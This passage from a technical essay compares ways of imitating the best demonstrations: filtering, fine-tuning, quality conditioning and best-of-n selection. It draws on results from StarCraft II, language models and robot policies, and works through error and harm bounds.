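Mohri and colleagues expect some data to do exactly that. In their view, language models cope well with unusual inputs but are vulnerable to wrong answers in familiar situations. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital. They derive a formula for when a filter helps, treating the model's prediction as a vote among similar training examples. Let P be the share of those examples that give the right answer, c the fraction of right examples that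 the filter keeps, and w the fraction of wrong ones it keeps. Filtering then improves the prediction by

−log( P + (1 − P)·w/c )

nats, which is positive whenever w is smaller than c and some of the examples are wrong.

For demonstrations, suppose that half the players make the right move in some situation, and that a filter keeps 40% of the right examples and 10% of the wrong ones. The probability of the right move rises from 50% to 80%, an improvement of 0.47 nats. If 95% of the players already make the right move, the same filter raises the probability only to 98.7%, an improvement of 0.04 nats. If the filter removes every right example of a rare situation but keeps a wrong one, c in the formula is zero and the loss is infinite.

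Web text seems to be closer to the 95% case, at least for facts. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Most documents did neither, but supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1 in every subject.

Demonstrations from people of mixed skill are often closer to the 50% case. A weak chess player and a strong one can choose different moves in the same position, and the weak player's move counts as a wrong answer. The key-and-door puzzle described earlier is an extreme example. Cloning all the random runs almost never solved it, even with ten times as many runs. A larger network wouldn't have helped, because random movement was the correct prediction.

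Other demonstrations fall between these extremes, and their effect depends largely on whether the model can distinguish the demonstrators. A web page's quality is usually clear within a few lines, so a large model can predict a careful writer's next word without confusing it with a spammer's. In the experiment with shuffled documents, adding twice as many shuffled documents as normal ones helped the 330-million-parameter model on average, but not when it had to predict a document's first token, when it had no evidence yet of whether the document was shuffled.

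A policy at the start of a game is in a similar position, because no earlier moves indicate how skilled the player is. If it was trained on everyone, its opening moves will be a mixture of strong and weak play. Later on, its own moves become the evidence. A policy that has just blundered may therefore continue to play like someone who blunders, since that is what usually followed in the recordings. (This is an inference from how such models work, and the text experiments didn't test it.)

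Mohri and colleagues also measure success differently. They mainly report how well a model predicts the next token of good text from the good text before it. This is similar to measuring how well a policy predicts an expert's next move from the expert's game so far. But an engineer who deploys a policy wants it to play at an expert level. A model could predict players of every level perfectly and still play no better than the group's average when it samples its own moves.

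The researchers did check three question-answering benchmarks and found roughly the same trends, though with much more noise. Such tests show that the model has learned the right answers, but they supply a well-written question as context. Nait Saada and colleagues found that strict filters often raised the loss on good text while improving test accuracy, which is another reason not to rely on prediction loss alone.

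Supervised fine-tuning of language models is closer to the case of demonstrations, because each example shows a good response to a request. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports fine-tuning the same model twice, once on about 2.08 million lightly checked examples and once on the 1.145 million that passed the strictest checks. The average score on six benchmarks was 67.78 with the larger set and 68.83 with the smaller one, which the researchers take as evidence that quality matters more than quantity. But the score rose by 10 points on one benchmark of difficult reasoning problems, and without that benchmark the average would have fallen from 69.6 to 68.9. On one of the two programming benchmarks, the score fell by 6 points. The value of this filter therefore depends heavily on what the model is for.

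## Using all the demonstrations while favoring the best

After a strict filter, a policy has to learn everything from the kept set, even basic skills that the discarded demonstrations showed just as well. An engineer can avoid this waste by training on all n demonstrations and favoring the best in some other way. The options are a second round of training, a quality label, or a choice among several attempts when the system runs. (A milder alternative is to filter softly by giving better demonstrations more weight, as *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* does.)

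### A second round of training on the best

The engineer first trains a network to imitate all the demonstrations, then continues training it on the kept set alone. This second round, called fine-tuning, is short and makes small adjustments, so the network keeps most of what it learned in the first.

Mathieu and colleagues used fine-tuning in StarCraft II, where strict filtering alone had failed. They first trained a policy on all 2.8 million episodes, which gave the 84% win rate reported earlier. They then fine-tuned it on 21,836 episodes in which a player rated above 6200 won, using a learning rate 50 times lower and a tenth as many training observations. The win rate rose to 89%. With a lower sampling temperature, the fine-tuned policy won 95% of its games, compared with 88% for the original. Longer training probably doesn't explain the gain, because the original policy had stopped improving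 by the end of its run.

The fine-tuning set closely resembled the 32,447 top-rated wins that had produced the weakest policy when used alone. So the top players' wins were worth imitating, but there were too few of them to learn the whole game from. Judging by average episode length, fine-tuning went through each episode about 37 times, compared with about 250 times when training from scratch.

A similar process lets a pretrained language model learn from about 1,000 curated examples. In the error bound of Foster and colleagues, the number of demonstrations needed is proportional to log|Π|, which measures how much there is to learn. A pretrained model can already write in many different ways, and the examples may only have to determine which one to use. Suppose there are a million possibilities. Then log|Π| is 13.8, and with δ = 5% the bound on the squared Hellinger distance after 1,000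 examples is 0.034, out of a maximum of 2. If the model also had to learn a new skill with a log|Π| of 10,000, the bound would guarantee nothing until there were more than 10,000 examples. (The numbers are invented.)

This agrees with the results on competition mathematics described earlier, where 1,000 solutions chosen from a pool of 59,000 were enough for ordinary problems but more data kept helping on the hardest ones. A small curated set is a good choice when the pretrained model can nearly do the task already.

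Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee the 1/p bound on harm. The bound would hold if the second round produced an exact mixture, a policy that behaves like D with probability 1 − λ and like Q_p with probability λ. No run would then be more than 1 − λ + λ/p times as likely as under D, which is about 50 times for p = 1% and λ = 0.5. But fine-tuning adjusts parameters that affect many situations at once, so fitting the best games can also change what the policy does in situations that never arise in those games, and the fine-tuning loss doesn't penalize this. A low learning rate and a short run make large changes less likely, but they don't limit how much more probable a harmful action can become.

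For language models, there may be no suitable p. The bound compares the kept demonstrations with the distribution they came from, but people or a stronger model may have written the curated examples specially, in which case they aren't the top fraction of the pretraining text. Choosing 1,000 solutions from a pool of 59,000 gives a harm multiplier of 59, but this is relative to the pool, which could itself be more or less harmful than the pretraining text.

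### Asking for high quality

The second approach gives each demonstration a quality label. The network learns to predict the action from the situation and the label, and the engineer supplies a high label when the system runs. Researchers call this conditioning on quality.

Mathieu and colleagues gave their networks the player's rating as an input and set it to the highest value during play. They don't report a win rate without this input, so its effect is unknown. All their cloned policies had it, so the earlier comparison with strict filters was between two ways of imitating the best players. The policy that won 84% of its games was trained on all the players but set to play like a top-rated one, and it did better than the policies trained on strictly filtered data. Fine-tuning still added five points, so the rating input hadn't captured everything useful in the top games.

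The same researchers tried labeling each episode as a win or a loss and then asking the policy for a win. This made no difference, and the policy seemed not to use the label. They think this is partly because opponents are unpredictable.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives an example of how such a label can be almost useless. Demonstrators choose equally often between two options, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The better option was used in 50.5% of the successful runs, so a policy that imitates those runs succeeds 50.005% of the time. The demonstrators succeed 50% of the time, so this is only 1% of the possible improvement. A single action in a long game of StarCraft probably has a similarly small effect on who wins, so winners' actions look much like losers' actions.

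Russo proves an exact relationship between the change in the policy and the benefit. Let π be the demonstrators' policy in some situation and π₊ the policy that imitates only successful runs. If the system chooses its next action from π₊ and then continues as the demonstrators would, its chance of success rises by a proportion equal to the chi-squared divergence

χ²(π₊‖π) = Σ π(a) ( π₊(a)/π(a) − 1 )².

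In the example, the two probability ratios are 0.99 and 1.01, so the divergence is 0.0001, and the success rate rises by 0.01% of its original value. This gives engineers a quick test. If a policy's action probabilities barely change when the label changes, the label probably won't improve performance much. Russo also proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, provided that "success" is what the designer wants.

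Conditioning on too high a score can lower performance because, like a strict filter, it can select for luck. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options. One reliably gave a reward of about 0.9, and the other 99 averaged 0.5 but often gave rewards close to 0 or 1. Raising the score that counted as success helped at first, because the reliable option reached it more consistently. Beyond a certain point, only the other 99 options could reach it, and the policy became worse than the demonstrators.

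### What a request for quality costs

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a formula for the ideal conditioned policy. With g as the requested outcome, the probability of action a in situation x is

D(a|x) · P(g|x, a)/P(g|x).

The fraction measures how much the action raises the chance of getting g. In a task without luck, multiplying these fractions over a whole run gives 1/P(g) if the run achieves g and zero otherwise. This is the filtered distribution again, where p is the share of demonstrations with the requested label. If an engineer divides the demonstrations into five equal groups and asks for the best group, the harm multiplier is 5. Asking for the top 1% still uses 4.6 nats of divergence budget, even though the network trained on all the demonstrations.

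No bound holds if the engineer asks for a quality that no demonstration has. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* tested such requests on a simulated walking robot. When most of the recordings were poor, a simple network's performance dropped sharply once the requested reward was well above the best in the data. A transformer, which received the request as a separate input, kept performing well. When the researchers merged the request with the description of the robot's state, the transformer became unreliable too. They conclude that it had been stable because it could ignore impossible requests.

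Training on all the data doesn't eliminate the shortage of good examples either. For a task of H steps, Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the reward lost through imperfect learning by

(C/α) · H² · √(2ℓ).

Here ℓ is the average error in the learned action probabilities over all situations and outcomes, measured as a KL divergence. C accounts for the conditioned policy visiting some situations more often than the demonstrators did (it is not the maximum harm here). The most important term is α, the lowest probability in any situation that a demonstrator goes on to achieve the requested outcome. If high scores are rare, a network can have a low average error by predicting actions very well in ordinary runs, even if it predicts them badly in high-scoring runs.

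The bound of Foster and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion, by a calculation made here for tasks without luck. The squared Hellinger distance, averaged over all labels, is at most 2L/n. A label that applies to a fraction p of the demonstrations contributes p times its own squared distance to that average, so its squared distance could be as large as 2L/(pn). This is the same limit as for a filter that keeps a fraction p of the demonstrations.

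Sometimes the required outcome is very rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task in which most scores are more common after the worse of two first moves. Only a score above H/2 shows that the other move is better, and reaching it takes a long series of choices, each of which demonstrators make a tenth of the time. With H = 20 steps, fewer than one run in ten billion would score high enough. A filter would have the same problem, because it also selects whole runs by their scores.

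In less extreme tasks, conditioning can do much better than the worst case. Brandfonbrener and colleagues note that a model with enough structure can use low-scoring runs to learn about high-scoring ones. If strong and weak StarCraft players select units in the same way, for example, the network can learn unit selection from everyone's games and use the rare top games to learn what top players do differently. But it also has to learn how behavior varies with quality, which may require a more complex model and cancel some of the advantage. Conditioning did well on a simulated pen-handling task with only 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations, of which a 10% filter would have kept two or three.

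### Robots that train on good and bad examples

Several recent vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, use quality labels. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to estimate how far the robot was from finishing its task. They used these estimates to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected, then trained the policy on all the actions and their labels. They chose labels over weighting because weighting ignores or nearly ignores much of the data. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The method also included practice by the robot and corrections by people, so these gains can't be credited to the labels alone.

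Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, added labels for speed, mistakes and overall quality on a scale of 1 to 5. Their data included failures and recordings of earlier models, and they argue that without such labels, a policy trained on this mixture would average different strategies and perform poorly. When the robot runs, the instruction specifies fast, high-quality work without mistakes. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) also adds an estimate of action quality to the written instruction.

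Amin and colleagues describe a way to strengthen the effect of a label. The system divides each action's probability with the "good" label by its probability without a label, and raises this ratio to a power β. It then multiplies the unlabeled probability by the result and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Setting β to 1 gives ordinary conditioning. By our calculation, if β is at least 1 and the label applies to a fraction p of the actions in a situation, no action becomes more than (1/p)^β times as likely. With p = 10%, increasing β from 1 to 2 raises this limit from 10 to 100. When labels apply to single actions, the permitted harm can compound over a run, as it can with filters on single actions.

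Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, compared conditioning with other methods on the same data. They scored 5,000 human demonstrations recorded in a simulator by how steadily each made progress, and divided them into five quality levels. They trained three robot models with and without the quality labels, fine-tuned every policy on 354 demonstrations of 24 new tasks, and tested each policy 1,200 times. The conditioned policies received the top label during fine-tuning and testing. The table shows the results for the best-performing version of the labels.

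| Robot model | Success with plain cloning | Success with conditioning | Average relative gain over three training runs (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 3.9% ± 5.8% |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 23% ± 45% |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 5.6% ± 5.4% |

The success rates are from one training run. Conditioning beat plain cloning on average for all three models, but the results varied a lot between runs. It did better in six of the nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. For X-VLA, keeping only the top half of the data worked better than conditioning under all four scoring methods the researchers tried. For π0.5, conditioning did better than this filter on average. In a separate test on a physical robot, conditioning succeeded 32.5% of the time and plain cloning 31.7%, a difference of two successes in 240 attempts.

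These results suggest a modest benefit at most. But the filter kept half of the demonstrations, so it didn't make data very scarce. Comparing against a filter that keeps only 5% or 1% would better test conditioning's main advantage.

A quality label can also stop working as intended after further training. After Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a conditioned SmolVLA policy without labels, asking it for top quality lowered its success rate by 2.4 points, whereas the same request raised the rate by 1.9 points if they kept the label during fine-tuning.

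### Choosing among several attempts

The third approach selects for quality after training. The engineer clones all n demonstrations, and for each task the system produces about 1/p candidates, scores them and uses the best. The language-model quantilizer described earlier works this way. A single sample is only as good as a capable person's usual work. The best of 100 samples is closer to that person's best work, but it can also be something the person would almost never do.

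The toy model shows why this is attractive when demonstrations are scarce. The imitation loss is √(d/n) instead of √(d/(pn)), because the model trains on everything. The gain from selection is the average score of the best of several random draws, which is 1.54 standard deviations for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. The table compares the net performance of the two approaches, again with d = 100 and an accurate score. (The figures for selection are calculated here and assume that candidates vary in quality as much as the demonstrations do.)

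| Demonstrations (n) | 10% filter | Best of 10 | 1% filter | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 1.22 | −0.50 | 2.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.67 | 2.41 |
| 100,000 | 1.65 | 1.51 | 2.35 | 2.48 |

With 1,000 demonstrations, keeping only the top 1% fails, but choosing the best of 100 candidates produces a large gain. With 100,000 demonstrations, keeping only the top 10% works slightly better than choosing the best of ten candidates, because a random member of the top tenth scores higher on average than the best of ten draws.

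Mathieu and colleagues tested a more elaborate form of selection in StarCraft II. Their system sampled about 20 candidate actions at each decision and used a learned model of the game to look ahead and compare them. This raised the win rate against the built-in bot from 92% to 95%, and the policy's Elo rating, a measure of strength against a range of opponents, from 1425 to 1578. However, the system took longer to choose each action.

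### The same worst case

Selection improves average performance in the toy model, but it doesn't improve the guarantee on harm. Choosing among 1/p candidates makes no output more than 1/p times as likely, so, as noted earlier,

expected harm ≤ (3E_D[h] + 4CL/n)/p.

C is again the maximum harm. This is the same bound as for filtering first, although the estimation term arises differently. Filtering first leaves fewer demonstrations, so the policy makes more mistakes. Selecting afterward starts with a policy that makes fewer mistakes, but it can make each of them up to 1/p times as likely.

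In the earlier example, a situation with one catastrophic action came up once in 1,000 runs, and a policy trained on the 1,000 kept demonstrations caused a catastrophe at an average rate of 0.00018. Training on all 100,000 demonstrations practically eliminates that risk, because about 100 of them cover the situation. For a situation that comes up once in 100,000 runs, the same reasoning gives an average catastrophe rate of about 0.0000018 after training on the full dataset. If the engineer then selects the best of 100 simulated runs, and the catastrophic runs happen to score highest, the rate rises to 0.00018 again.

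In practice, the harm from selection depends on how the imitator's mistakes score. With n = 100,000 and L = 10, at most 0.02% of the imitator's runs are of a kind that D never produces. Cloning only the top 1% of demonstrations would raise this limit to 2%. If mistakes tend to score badly, choosing the best of 100 runs removes most of them. If they score like other runs, their share stays at 0.02%. It approaches 2% only if they outscore almost everything else. Selection is therefore usually safer than cloning the top 1% if the score is reliable for unfamiliar behavior, but it loses this advantage if bad runs can get high scores they don't deserve.

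A human player's rating doesn't show which of 100 candidate moves is best, so the engineer needs a model that evaluates the moves themselves. Because that model learned from what demonstrators did, it may badly overestimate a move they never tried. Mathieu and colleagues saw signs of this when they used their search to produce training targets as well as to choose actions during play. The policy quickly collapsed to a few actions whose value the model overestimated. In another test, they trained a policy to imitate the search's choices and then applied the search again, which made play worse. They think the search was probably finding unfamiliar actions with inflated values.

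Robots pose a further difficulty, because a physical robot can't make 100 complete attempts and keep only the best. It has to choose among short sequences of movements before carrying them out. *Learning from Mixed-Quality Deployment Experience for Robot Manipulation* (2026) combines this with quality labels. The policy receives a "high quality" label and samples several short sequences, and a learned critic helps choose among them. If the label applies to half of the data and the system samples ten candidates, a sequence can become 20 times as likely at one decision. Over two decisions, a particular pair can become 400 times as likely. (These limits are calculated here for a perfect imitator.)

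An engineer can avoid the extra computation at each use by training a second model on the selected outputs. Russo describes this as a core part of how developers train language models after pretraining. The imitator can produce as many outputs as the computing budget allows, so the second model need not be short of examples. The second model still learns any harmful behavior that selection favored.

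The table compares the three approaches with ordinary filtering.

| Approach | Data used | Error on ordinary skills | Safety bound | Run-time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, then clone | The best pn | High if pn is small | 1/p for Q_p, plus estimation error for the learned policy | One attempt |
| Clone everything, then fine-tune on the best | All n, then the best pn | Low, unless fine-tuning overwrites earlier learning | None guaranteed | One attempt |
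| Label quality and ask for the best | All n | Low if the model shares skills across quality levels | 1/p for an ideal policy, with the same worst-case estimation error as filtering; none if the request goes beyond the data | One attempt |
| Clone everything, then select at run time | All n | Low | (3E_D[h] + 4CL/n)/p, the same as for filtering | About 1/p attempts, each needing a score |
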